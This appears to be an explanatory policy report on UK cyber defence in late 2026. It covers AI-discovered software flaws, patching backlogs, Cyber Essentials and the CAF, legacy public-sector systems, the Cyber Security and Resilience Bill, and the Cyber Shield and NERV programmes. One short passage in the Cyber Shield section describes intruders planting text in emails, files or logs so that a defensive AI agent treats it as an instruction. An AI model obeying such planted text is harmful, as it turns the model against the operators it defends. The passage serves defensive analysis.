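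Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI.

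Only the National Security Agency's outage is firmly linked to patching. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The other outages may have had ordinary causes, since large systems fail every month. But if hurried patching can take down systems at one of the world's most technically capable agencies, a regional water company has good reason to be careful.

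The NCSC's exception for safety-critical systems is therefore sensible, but it means that the equipment whose failure would do the most harm will be the last to be patched.

### Whether AI discovery helps defenders or attackers more

Garrity argues that advanced models currently help defenders more than attackers. Software makers can search their own code and fix what they find before release, while attackers often have to work without the source code. The number of old flaws is also limited, and Talos expects the surge in new CVEs to level off once AI has worked through existing code. If so, the patch wave would be painful but temporary.

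Garrity's main evidence is that attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%. Because this is close to the overall rate of 1.4%, he concludes that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others. The comparison understates the danger of AI-found flaws, because most of them were only months old, whereas the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years. A better benchmark is the 1% of 2025's flaws that attackers had exploited by the end of that year. The rate for AI-found flaws is slightly higher, but with only 14 cases the difference could easily be chance. Another reason for caution is that Google found AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code on somebody else's computer, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*.

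Even people who expect defenders to win eventually are worried about the next few years. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, wrote in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition creates a "critical window of risk". This risk exists because, as the backlog in Anthropic's ledger shows, researchers can find flaws much faster than developers can fix them, and developers can release fixes faster than customers install them.

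AI found enormous numbers of new software flaws in 2026, which at first sight contradicts the Review's judgement that attackers will use AI more to scale up known techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The most striking examples are the two critical flaws in the programming language PHP that led to the rush of updates in late October.

But defenders found most of those flaws. There are few known exceptions, such as the criminals whose zero-day Google caught and the group in Changsha, although an attacker with a good zero-day has every reason to hide it. Greig reports that Google attributes the rise in exploitation in 2026 to the rapid use of serious flaws that were already public "rather than a flood of new zero-days". So far, the public evidence favours the Review's judgement about attackers.

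The two trends are also connected, because defenders' discoveries add to the known flaws that the NCSC expects attackers to exploit at scale. When a researcher uses AI to find a flaw and the maker patches it, the flaw becomes public, and attackers can use AI to work out how to exploit it. The PHP flaws became public in this way, and websites whose owners ignored the update became easier targets than they had been a month earlier.

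Whether AI discovery of software flaws helps an organisation or its attackers more depends on how quickly the organisation can install fixes. A cloud company that writes its own software and updates it every day gets most of the benefit and little of the risk. A water company with unsupported controllers gets no patches for them, while attackers learn more each month about the flaws in its equipment.

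## Basic security and outdated technology in UK organisations

Most large UK businesses report having the basic protections that the NCSC recommends, but only about a quarter of all businesses do. In the public sector, more than a quarter of technology is outdated and poses a risk. The NCSC's recommended protections appear to work well against ordinary attacks, although the government's most quoted figure, 92% fewer insurance claims, probably overstates their effect. They help less with old industrial equipment, which often cannot run current software.

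### What the NCSC asks for

Most of the NCSC's advice on AI-enabled attacks predates them. *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's 2026 Review, argues that security fundamentals are still the best way to repel many "commodity" attacks, which use cheap, widely available tools.

Basic security starts with up-to-date software and two-step verification, which block many of the common ways into a network. Limiting administrator rights restricts what an intruder can do once inside. An administrator's account can install programs across a network, so a gang that steals one can lock every computer at once. A gang that steals a clerk's account with few rights has more work to do. Backups let a victim recover without paying a ransom, provided the gang can't reach them from the same network.

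In early December 2026, Horne told the BBC that leaders of any large organisation without a technology renewal programme that reports to its board should set one up "by Monday lunch", Ingham reports. A useful programme would list each important system, the date its maker stops supporting it, and the money set aside to replace it. Reporting to the board matters because an IT manager can see that a server is too old but usually can't approve the cost of a new one.

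The NCSC also expects some defences to fail. Its guidance collection, *Disruptive cyber attacks*, covers preparation, the first steps after a serious attack, recovery and rebuilding. Horne told the BBC that the coming period "will be bumpy" but the country could get through it.

### The five controls of Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organisations that have basic controls in five areas.

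| Control | Example | What it mainly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | The office router refuses outside connections to the accounts server | Attacks on services that nobody meant to expose |
| Secure configuration | An engineer changes the factory-set password on a camera | Logins with default passwords and attacks on unneeded features |
| User access control | Staff have limited accounts and need a second code for cloud services | Stolen passwords and an intruder's spread through the network |
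| Malware protection | Security software stops a malicious attachment | Known malware, including much ransomware |
| Security updates | The firm installs critical fixes within 14 days | Attacks on known flaws |

The designers of Cyber Essentials assumed an attacker who comes in over the internet with publicly known tools. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that outside experts suggested many more controls, but each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for firms. Backups are not among the five required controls, so a certified firm could still lose all its data to ransomware.

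For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an independent assessor checks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls but adds a technical test by an outsider. The test can reveal a computer that the organisation mistakenly believes it has updated.

The Polish energy attack involved two weaknesses of the kind these controls address, default passwords and remote logins without multi-factor authentication. Basic measures may therefore hinder even state hackers, although such hackers have the time and skill to look for another way in.

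### The Cyber Assessment Framework

Regulators of critical infrastructure generally use a more demanding standard, the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). It has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting their impact. These are divided into 14 principles and about forty outcomes. For each outcome, an assessor checks the operator against a list of good and bad signs and marks the outcome as achieved, not achieved or, in many cases, partially achieved. The regulator decides which outcomes an operator must achieve.

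The CAF assesses what an organisation can do, while Cyber Essentials mostly checks whether it has particular controls. For example, a water company might have a pump controller that no longer gets patches. Unsupported equipment on the certified network is a reason to fail Cyber Essentials, but the company could still do well under the CAF if it knew about the weakness, kept the controller away from other systems and could run the pump by hand.

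The CAF also covers detection, which Cyber Essentials largely leaves out, so a company with Cyber Essentials certification may have nobody watching its network at night. A company that can detect an intruder has an advantage over the undefended networks in AISI's tests.

The CAF's main weakness is that it relies on judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether a company's monitoring is good enough, but would seldom disagree about whether a server has its latest update. Operators also rarely publish their results, because a list of failures would help attackers. The public therefore cannot compare the defences of, say, the water and energy sectors.

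### How well businesses are defended

The best public evidence on businesses in general is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) with the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to represent the whole country.

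| Measure | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Two-step login for any network or application | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Board member responsible for cyber security | 31% | 52% | 68% |
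| Reviews the risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

The low overall figures mostly reflect very small firms, which far outnumber larger ones. A café with four staff has little need for a formal incident response plan. The results for large businesses matter more for infrastructure, but the sample included only 155 of them, so a figure of 70% could easily be seven points too high or too low.

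The answers also depend on what the respondent knows and is willing to admit. Organisations with a policy of updating within 14 days may not follow it, and Moody's finding that organisations typically take three months to patch exploited flaws suggests that many do not.

Progress has not been steady. The share of businesses with controls in all five areas fell from 29% in the 2020/2021 survey to 24% in the latest one. In the past year, the share of small businesses (10 to 49 staff) with a business continuity plan that covered cyber security fell from 53% to 44%, while the share of the smallest firms with two-step login rose from 35% to 43%.

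Some of the gaps are in sectors that the country depends on. Only 17% of transport and storage businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 54% in finance and insurance. Horne told the BBC that he had a lot of confidence in financial services and did not have a second bank account, which the AI minister had suggested people might want in case of disruption.

Suppliers are another weakness. If a hospital relied on ten large suppliers and each had an independent 70% chance of having all five controls, the chance that all ten had them would be less than 3%. A gang may need only one weak supplier, as the attack on Synnovis showed. Among businesses that used AI or were considering it, only 24% had security practices for it. This gives some support to the NCSC's concern that AI tools create new openings for attackers.

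On the other hand, the share of businesses that reported a ransomware attack fell from 3% to 1% in a year, though 1% is still about 14,000 businesses. The research ended in December 2025, before the surge in flaws found by AI, so the fall is weak evidence that attacks will stay low in 2027.

The survey was not designed for infrastructure, which is the biggest problem with using it to test the NCSC's warning. It excludes public bodies outside education, such as the NHS, councils and the DWP. It also groups utilities with manufacturers, so a result for that group may describe manufacturers better than utilities.

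#### How many have the certificate

In the survey, 5% of businesses said they followed Cyber Essentials, up from 3% a year earlier. Among large businesses the figure rose from 21% to 35%. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews many of the same organisations each year, recorded a similar rise among medium and large businesses, from 23% to 30%.

The number of actual certificates looks much smaller. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held one in February 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible. The five million include sole traders, whom the DSIT survey leaves out, but 5% of the businesses the survey represents would still be about 70,000, more than twice the number of certificates.

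Growth since then explains some of the difference. Some respondents may also have confused following the advice with holding the certificate. In the DSIT survey, 18% did not know whether their business followed Cyber Essentials or a similar standard, although Ipsos had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security.

### Old technology in the public sector

In 2024, "risky legacy" systems made up 28% of the public sector's technology, according to POST. This figure relies on organisations reporting their own systems, so it misses old servers they have lost track of. It also does not measure how much harm each system could do, since a forgotten archive and the computer that pays pensions might each count as one legacy system.

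In January 2025, the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that independent assessors had checked 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in their resilience. Departments were also using at least 228 legacy systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. This lack of knowledge is arguably worse than the known gaps, because departments cannot plan around weaknesses they have not measured.

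POST reports that the NAO attributes the slow replacement of outdated technology to cultural barriers, a lack of skills, high costs and divided responsibilities. A larger budget alone would not solve all of these problems. For example, if one team runs a benefits database, another owns the building and a contractor holds the only copy of the manual, someone would still have to decide who should replace the database.

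However, the way budgets are set encourages organisations to delay replacing old technology. The government's 2025 *State of digital government review* found that funding decisions usually put short-term, predictable returns ahead of long-term resilience and security. Officials can count the staff time saved by a new online form within a year, but the main benefit of replacing a server is preventing an attack that might not have happened, which does not appear in the accounts.

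The same pressure exists outside Whitehall. In November 2026, less than three weeks after Horne's speech about "tech on the cheap", the NAO warned that further savings at the BBC could reduce its data and cyber capability and delay the replacement of ageing technology (Priestley, 2026, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*).

### How the £14.7 billion estimate was made

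The government estimates that cyberattacks cost the UK £14.7 billion a year. Researchers reached this total by estimating the average cost of a significant attack to a business, about £195,000, and scaling it up to the whole country. GRC Solutions' *How Cyber Essentials helps organisations avoid a £195,000 risk* gives both figures, which together imply about 75,000 significant attacks a year.

An average like this is very sensitive to a few disasters. If 9,999 attacks cost £5,000 each and one costs £1.9 billion, the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, the average is £195,000, although no victim lost anything close to that. A research team that included one more or one fewer disaster could have reached a very different total.

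The DSIT survey suggests much lower costs. The median business that had suffered a breach put the cost of its worst one at £0, and only about 5% reported £4,000 or more. That 5% is roughly 31,000 businesses. To account for £14.7 billion, they would have had to lose an average of about £480,000 each.

Neither source is obviously right. DSIT warns that its survey does not fully capture rare, very expensive attacks, and respondents may forget the cost of staff time or lost customers. The survey also leaves out most of the public sector. But the gap between the sources is so large that £14.7 billion is best treated as a rough sign that attacks cost billions. The figure also covers attacks of every kind, so it does not show how much AI has added to the cost.

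### Whether the basics work

Ministers and the NCSC often cite insurance data as proof that Cyber Essentials works. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* includes the same figure.

A year earlier, the figure was 80%. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), that figure compared certified organisations with those that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This is better than comparing certified organisations with all others, because both groups at least had the same cover.

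The change from 80% to 92% is suspicious. It means that for every 100 claims from uncertified firms, an equal number of certified firms went from making 20 claims to 8. The controls could hardly have improved that much in a year. More likely, the number of claims was small or the insurers changed the group they studied.

Selection is a larger problem, because firms that seek a security certificate are probably more careful than others and might have had fewer claims anyway. The table shows how much this could matter if there are 100 claims from uncertified firms for every 8 from certified ones.

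| Claims the certified firms would have made without the controls | Reduction due to the controls |
|---|---|
| 100 | 92% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 8 | None |

Even if certified firms were more careful to begin with, and would have made only a fifth as many claims as other firms without the controls, the controls would have prevented 60% of those claims. The controls could have had no effect only if certified firms were already less than a twelfth as likely to claim. That is hard to believe, so basic controls probably reduce claims substantially.

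The effect may look larger than it is because of how the insurance is provided. Organisations with a turnover below £20 million automatically get cyber liability cover when they certify their whole organisation, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. An owner who never asked for the cover may forget about it and not claim. In the DSIT survey, 22% of businesses did not know whether they had any cyber insurance.

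Other data could make the controls look worse than they are. The UK government's longitudinal survey found that organisations were more likely to adopt the five controls after a harmful incident. Someone who compared past incidents at firms with and without the controls might therefore conclude that the controls make incidents more likely. Following the same firms over time helps, but a firm that has just had an unusually bad year would probably have a better one next, whether or not it adopted the controls.

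A technical test avoids these problems. The UK government's evaluation of the scheme cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could use over the internet, all of which remained open without the controls. This supports the NCSC's advice more directly than the insurance data, because the researchers compared the same vulnerabilities with and without the controls.

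However, the study counted vulnerabilities, not successful attacks, and assumed that firms apply the controls properly. It is also more than ten years old. On a network with 200 such vulnerabilities, controls that fixed 99% of them would leave two. A human attacker in 2015 might have given up before finding those two, but an AI agent can try all 200 with little effort.

The NCSC could get a much clearer answer by offering free certification to a randomly chosen half of a large group of small firms, then comparing the two halves' incidents over the next two years. Careful firms would be equally common in both halves. In a comment published by RUSI, Jarnecki noted that the agency is investing in research into which interventions work, so such a trial may be possible.

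### Three choices for an old pump controller

A water company might have a pumping station with a controller from 2004 that its maker no longer patches. If engineers monitor the pump from a Windows 7 computer on the same network as the company's offices, an office worker who opens a malicious attachment could let an intruder reach the pump.

The company could replace the controller and the computer. This removes the known flaws and brings back regular patches, but the company has to stop the pump, test the new system and retrain its engineers. The replacement is going wrong if an old controller kept on temporarily is still running a year later, or if the installer has left a remote connection open with its factory-set password.

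It could instead **isolate** the controller by moving it to a separate network with no route from the office or the internet. The flaws remain, but far fewer attackers can reach them. Isolation tends to weaken over time because people make exceptions and don't remove them, such as when a manager wants live pump data on a laptop or a contractor asks for remote access over a holiday weekend. The warning signs are traffic that should not exist and engineers carrying files across on USB sticks.

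The option with the lowest upfront cost is to **accept the risk and monitor** it. The company leaves everything in place, pays someone to watch the network and trains staff to run the pump by hand. This makes sense if the station will close in two years. It has failed if alarms go unread overnight, or if managers renew the same risk register entry every year without setting an end date.

The next table compares the choices over ten years, using invented figures. Replacement costs £400,000, isolation costs £60,000 plus £10,000 a year, and monitoring costs £15,000 plus £25,000 a year. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 5% if the company does nothing, 3% with monitoring, 1% with isolation and 0.5% after replacement. Each successful attack costs the company £1 million and its customers another £4 million.

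| Choice | Spending | Expected attacks | Total cost to the company | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | 0.5 | £500,000 | £2,500,000 |
| Accept and monitor | £265,000 | 0.3 | £565,000 | £1,765,000 |
| Isolate | £160,000 | 0.1 | £260,000 | £660,000 |
| Replace | £400,000 | 0.05 | £450,000 | £650,000 |

If the company considers only its own losses, isolation is clearly the best choice and monitoring is worse than doing nothing. When customers' losses count too, replacement becomes slightly better than isolation, and doing nothing is by far the worst.

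A rise in attacks would have a similar effect. If AI made a successful attack five times as likely under every option, replacement would become the cheapest option for the company too, at £650,000, which illustrates Horne's argument.

The example also shows that a company can renew its technology without replacing everything at once. Isolation gives most of the benefit for less than half the money, and the company can do it in weeks. But it depends on people following the rules for ten years, which is probably the least realistic assumption in the table.

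### Objections to relying on the basics

#### Zero-days and skilled attackers

Prompt patching cannot stop a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before a patch exists. The NCSC designed Cyber Essentials to protect against attackers who use publicly known tools, not against zero-days. If AI lets ordinary criminals write their own exploits, there will be more attacks that the scheme was not designed to stop. Its 14-day limit for installing critical updates also looks long now that attackers sometimes exploit a new flaw within two days.

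But a zero-day often gives an intruder only initial access. Limiting administrator rights makes it harder to go further, and good backups make ransomware less profitable however the attackers got in. Google also attributes the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to flaws that were already public. Basic security measures therefore still protect against most of the danger, although AISI's result on a well-secured network suggests that they would not reliably stop the best AI models once those models were inside.

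#### Equipment that cannot meet the standard

A large manufacturer told DSIT's researchers that its machines "rely on old software" that would not comply with Cyber Essentials. Many infrastructure operators are probably in the same position. A firm can put such machines on a separate network and certify the rest, but it then loses the free insurance, which is only available if the whole organisation is certified. The certificate also does not cover the machines, which may be what an attacker most wants to reach.

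The CAF suits these operators better because isolation and recovery count towards meeting it, but it does not make the old equipment safe. At some point the spare parts run out or the last engineer who understands the system retires, and the operator has to replace the system in a hurry.

#### Firms without money

A small health and social care business told the researchers that economic pressure meant it could not just say "here's 18 grand, go and buy new computer systems". Much of the NCSC's advice costs far less to follow. Automatic updates and two-step login are usually free, and the agency offers small organisations a free Cyber Action Toolkit that guides them through simple steps towards certification, according to ACCA's *NCSC cybersecurity update*.

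Free advice is useful to a firm that has not turned on two-step login, but a care home whose records run on software that no longer gets updates needs money for a new system. Lack of attention also seems to be part of the problem. When asked where they looked for information or guidance on cyber security, only 1% of businesses named the NCSC.

#### Boards that do not pay the full cost

A board that delays an upgrade keeps the savings, while others bear much of the damage if an attack succeeds. Jaguar Land Rover relied on a £1.5 billion government loan guarantee to support its suppliers, and smaller suppliers were still at risk nearly two months after the attack, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The guarantee may have saved many jobs, but it left taxpayers carrying part of the risk from an attack on a private company, and other boards may now expect similar help.

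Horne appeals to executives' sense of responsibility and to their fear of having to explain a disaster. Customers and insurers can apply more direct pressure. In the DSIT survey, 26% of large businesses required their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, up from 10% a year earlier. One charity said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without the certification.

That pressure works on a supplier that could lose a contract, but much less well on a regional water company, whose household customers cannot switch to a competitor even if its pump controllers are outdated.

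## The government's response and its critics

Parliament has nearly finished passing a law that would make more companies protect essential services and report serious attacks within 24 hours, but many of its duties will probably not apply until around 2028. Ministers have also announced £130 million for AI that finds flaws and responds to attacks, but they have not said when it will be used. Critics in Parliament say the country is underprepared and the law is too narrow. Most of these measures will come too late to prevent an AI-powered ransomware attack in 2027, though some could limit the damage from later attacks.

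### Who the new law would cover

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend rules from 2018 that already apply to many operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Those rules require operators to manage cyber risks and allow regulators to fine them, whereas following the NCSC's advice is voluntary.

*The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, lists data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers among the organisations the bill would regulate. Westminster Brief, which published the government's case to the Lords, adds large load controllers to the list.

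| Newly covered | What they do | Why an attack on them matters |
|---|---|---|
| Larger data centres | Store and process other organisations' data | Many services can fail at once |
| Large and medium managed service providers | Run or support customers' IT | They have "deep access into their customers’ systems" |
| Large load controllers | Manage electricity flows to and from smart appliances | An intruder could switch many appliances at once and strain the grid |
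| Designated critical suppliers | Provide something an essential service depends on | One failure can stop the service |

The Bill leaves out some of the sectors that worry Horne most. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to MPs explaining why it does not cover food, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the official record of its progress. The Bill also excludes most of the public sector. A regulator might designate a company like Synnovis as a critical supplier, but the Bill would do little for a carmaker, a supermarket's fridges or, probably, the DWP. Since food and government both count as CNI, the attack the NCSC forecasts could hit a sector the Bill does not cover.

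### Reporting deadlines and fines

A regulated organisation would have to send its regulator and the NCSC a short notification within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres, managed service providers and some digital services would then have to identify the customers likely to be harmed and tell them what had happened.

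If a managed service provider found an intruder at 9am on Monday, its full report would be due by 9am on Thursday, and its duty to warn customers would begin only after it sent that report. It could and should warn them sooner, because the fastest model in AISI's December test typically took over a network in less than 16 hours.

The duty would also cover significant security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service, so an operator that found a foreign intruder in its network could have to report it. The reports would not be public, but they might give the NCSC a much better picture of how often states gain access to infrastructure networks.

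Business Quarter also describes how customers may doubt a genuine warning. Exclaimer, which sells email software, found that 46% of 1,000 UK adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer has a product to promote, but criminals did send scam texts to benefit claimants during the DWP outage, and a real warning to change a password looks much like a fake one.

As introduced, the Bill allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches, and up to £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. A company with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined up to £80 million, compared with a limit of £17 million for companies of any size under the 2018 rules.

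Large fines give boards a reason to care about losses that would otherwise fall on their customers. But a regulator must find a breach before it can impose a fine, and that takes inspectors who understand both computers and industrial equipment such as water pumps. The Bill's explanatory notes, published by UK Parliament (2025), list a power to impose charges, which could help pay for these inspectors.

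### The Bill's remaining stages

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025 and MPs passed it on 16 June 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the House of Lords defeated the government twice in October. Peers voted for regular reviews of whether the law is fit for purpose, and for a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat to Britain.

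The reviews would probably matter more than the register of hostile states, which would do little about criminal ransomware gangs. The Bill has been in development for more than five years. AISI's slowest estimate is that the length of hacking task AI models can complete doubles every eight months. At that rate, it would grow about 180-fold in five years, so rules written at the start could be badly out of date by the end.

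MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. It becomes law once both Houses agree on the text and the King gives Royal Assent, a formality. That could happen before the end of the year.

Most of the new duties will not take effect at Royal Assent, because many of them need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. According to the website compliancehub.wiki (2026), the main duties will probably take effect around 2028, after a consultation, and organisations that wait for the final rules may have only about a year to prepare. This timetable is unofficial but fits how the government usually brings in such laws.

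Ministers have added to the Bill as it has progressed. In August 2026 they proposed further measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Such a ban could keep unsafe equipment out of new projects, but operators that already rely on a banned supplier might need years to replace that supplier's products.

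### Two action plans with similar names

The National Cyber Action Plan is the government's forthcoming strategy for defending the whole economy against criminal and state hackers. Officials first planned to publish it by the end of 2025 as a national cyber strategy. They renamed it, postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and then missed a new date in mid-November. They now aim to publish it on 9 December, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). A government spokesperson would not discuss the timing but said ministers were still committed to publishing it.

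The NCSC and regulators are still working without the plan, so a delay of nearly a year does not leave the country undefended. But companies are deciding how much to spend on security in 2027 without knowing what the government will ask of them or pay for.

In January 2026, ministers published the Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers the public sector's own systems. In his *2026 Statement on the Government Cyber Action Plan*, the minister Ian Murray said that departments must stop acting alone and "defend as one". A new Government Cyber Unit leads the work with more than £210 million.

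Ministers announced another £90 million package in April and the £130 million for AI defences in October. These sums may overlap or cover different numbers of years, so adding them could overstate the amount of new money.

### The proposed ban on ransom payments

In July 2025 the Home Office said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban. Other victims would have to tell the government before they paid. The ban still needs legislation, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, did not include it.

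A ban on ransom payments is meant to make attacks on essential services unprofitable, but cheap AI makes that harder. If an attack costs a gang £50,000 in wages and tools, and each victim who pays hands over £500,000, the gang breaks even when 10% of victims pay. If AI cuts the cost to £5,000, the gang breaks even when 1% pay, so a few victims who secretly broke the law by paying could keep the attacks profitable.

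A ban could still divert gangs to other targets. A gang with time for one attack would rather hit a retailer that might pay than a hospital that legally can't. But if AI agents carry out most of each attack, the gang may have time for both.

The obvious objection to banning ransom payments is that a hospital with no working backups could lose its last way of recovering patient records. Paying is unreliable, since the criminals may not have a working key, as in the JadePuffer case. But a minister who had to tell a hospital not to try would be in a terrible position, and the ban will be hard to defend unless the government also helps operators restore their systems quickly.

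The ban would not directly affect whether the NCSC's forecast comes true, because the forecast requires an attack, not a payment.

### How Cyber Shield is meant to work

The £130 million for AI defences is part of a package of more than £600 million that the chancellor, John Healey, announced before the October Budget. Of the £130 million, £60 million is for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million is for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

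NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a chapter of the Annual Review, describes the first programme as an effort to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". For example, an AI agent might notice a payroll clerk's account logging in at 3am from a new country, check what else the account has opened, and block it before anyone reads the alert. Muncaster (2026) reported in July, in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, that the NCSC leads the work and wants AI companies as partners.

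Of the £60 million, £25 million is for a challenge fund for British AI and security companies. Part of the rest is for planning a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test AI defences under a regulator's supervision. The government has so far promised only to work out what the sandbox would involve.

*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be used or how far they would act without human oversight. The second omission is more serious, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose Cyber Shield examined a million events a day, of which ten were part of an attack. If it caught 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would flag about ten malicious events and 1,000 harmless ones. If it then blocked everything it flagged without human review, about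 99% of the blocked events would be harmless.

Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would still leave about as many false alarms as real ones. The designers could let the agent take only actions that are easy to undo, such as asking a user to log in again, and have a person handle anything that might stop a pump or close a ward. That would give up some of the speed that is the main reason for using AI.

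Attackers would also try to use the agents against their owners. A defensive agent reads emails, files and logs, where an intruder can plant text that the agent might treat as an instruction. An agent with permission to change settings at dozens of operators would be an attractive target.

### How NERV is meant to work

NERV is to use AI tools to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It might, for example, discover that a water company's remote access system runs software with a known flaw, check whether an attacker could get in, and warn the company. It is less clear who will run the centre or how it will get permission to test private companies' systems.

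The idea has had some success in government. Two pilots with advanced AI models helped to find and fix more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The press release's opening summary omits the word "potential", but the word matters because AI tools often report flaws that turn out to be harmless.

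NERV could easily find more weaknesses than operators can fix, as Anthropic's search of open-source software did. If it sent a small water company 400 warnings, its staff would have to decide which to deal with first, and some would be about equipment that nobody can patch. The centre would be more useful if it sent ten warnings about flaws that attackers could use immediately and stayed in touch until someone had fixed them.

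Its records would need exceptional protection, because a list of unfixed weaknesses in British infrastructure would be very valuable to Russia or China. Testing could also accidentally disrupt industrial equipment.

In *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, Galbraith (2026) argues that both programmes depend on execution as well as technology. Staffing is part of the readiness problem. The government plans a new NCSC centre in Manchester to train its cyber and AI specialists, but training them will take time, and private companies will try to hire them.

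### Criticism from Parliament and outside experts

On 16 November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the UK "underprepared" for "potentially catastrophic risks", including cyberattacks from Russia, China and Iran. It said the government "appears complacent". The committee accepted that the Bill would set a useful minimum standard, but wanted it to cover more organisations and wanted regulators to have enough money to enforce it.

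Some of the strongest evidence came from inside government. Michael Brunton-Spall, deputy director of cyber services at the Government Cyber Unit, told the committee that the public sector has "extremely low levels of resilience". He could have had a reason to exaggerate, since his unit might get more money if peers took the problem seriously. But officials rarely criticise the government's own defences so bluntly, and auditors had already found large gaps. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government's plans were inadequate given the severity of the threat.

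The committee also told ministers to "stop being squeamish" about telling the public about the threats the country faces. The public already hears many warnings about cyberattacks but is given too little evidence. Explaining why nationally significant incidents have fallen sharply would help more than another alarming speech.

The Cabinet Office replied that it would carefully review the report, and that action across government and society "is exactly what this government is doing". The reply did not address the complaint about the Bill's scope. Ministers could reasonably have argued for starting with a narrower law because covering thousands more organisations at once would overwhelm regulators.

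A survey published the next day found similar worries among MPs. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 51% thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks, and 47% thought it was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. Polls of MPs usually question about 100 of the 650. With a random sample of that size, either figure could be about nine points too high or too low, so it is uncertain whether more than half of all MPs thought the country was failing to keep pace.

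The survey also came from NCC Group, a security company that submitted evidence on the Bill and could gain customers from stricter rules. Few MPs have inspected a power station's defences, so their answers mainly show political concern. That concern could still help a minister who wants money or parliamentary time for cyber security.

Analysts had doubts before the NCSC's November warning. RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) quotes its analyst Jamie MacColl on the plan for the government's own systems, published in January 2026. MacColl saw more urgency but was sceptical that the plan's measures and funding could make a difference. These comments predate the £130 million announcement and the latest changes to the Bill.

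### Whether the law should require tests of AI models

AISI tests advanced AI models with the cooperation of the companies that make them, and no British law requires a company to submit a model before release. The government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI is also voluntary, as POST notes.

The Bill could change that. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

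Smith (2026), in the UnHerd opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. Smith says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. Smith also says that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier. The two accounts are compatible, because an amendment can have a modest stated purpose and still grant wide powers. This amendment's practical effect will depend on the later rules.

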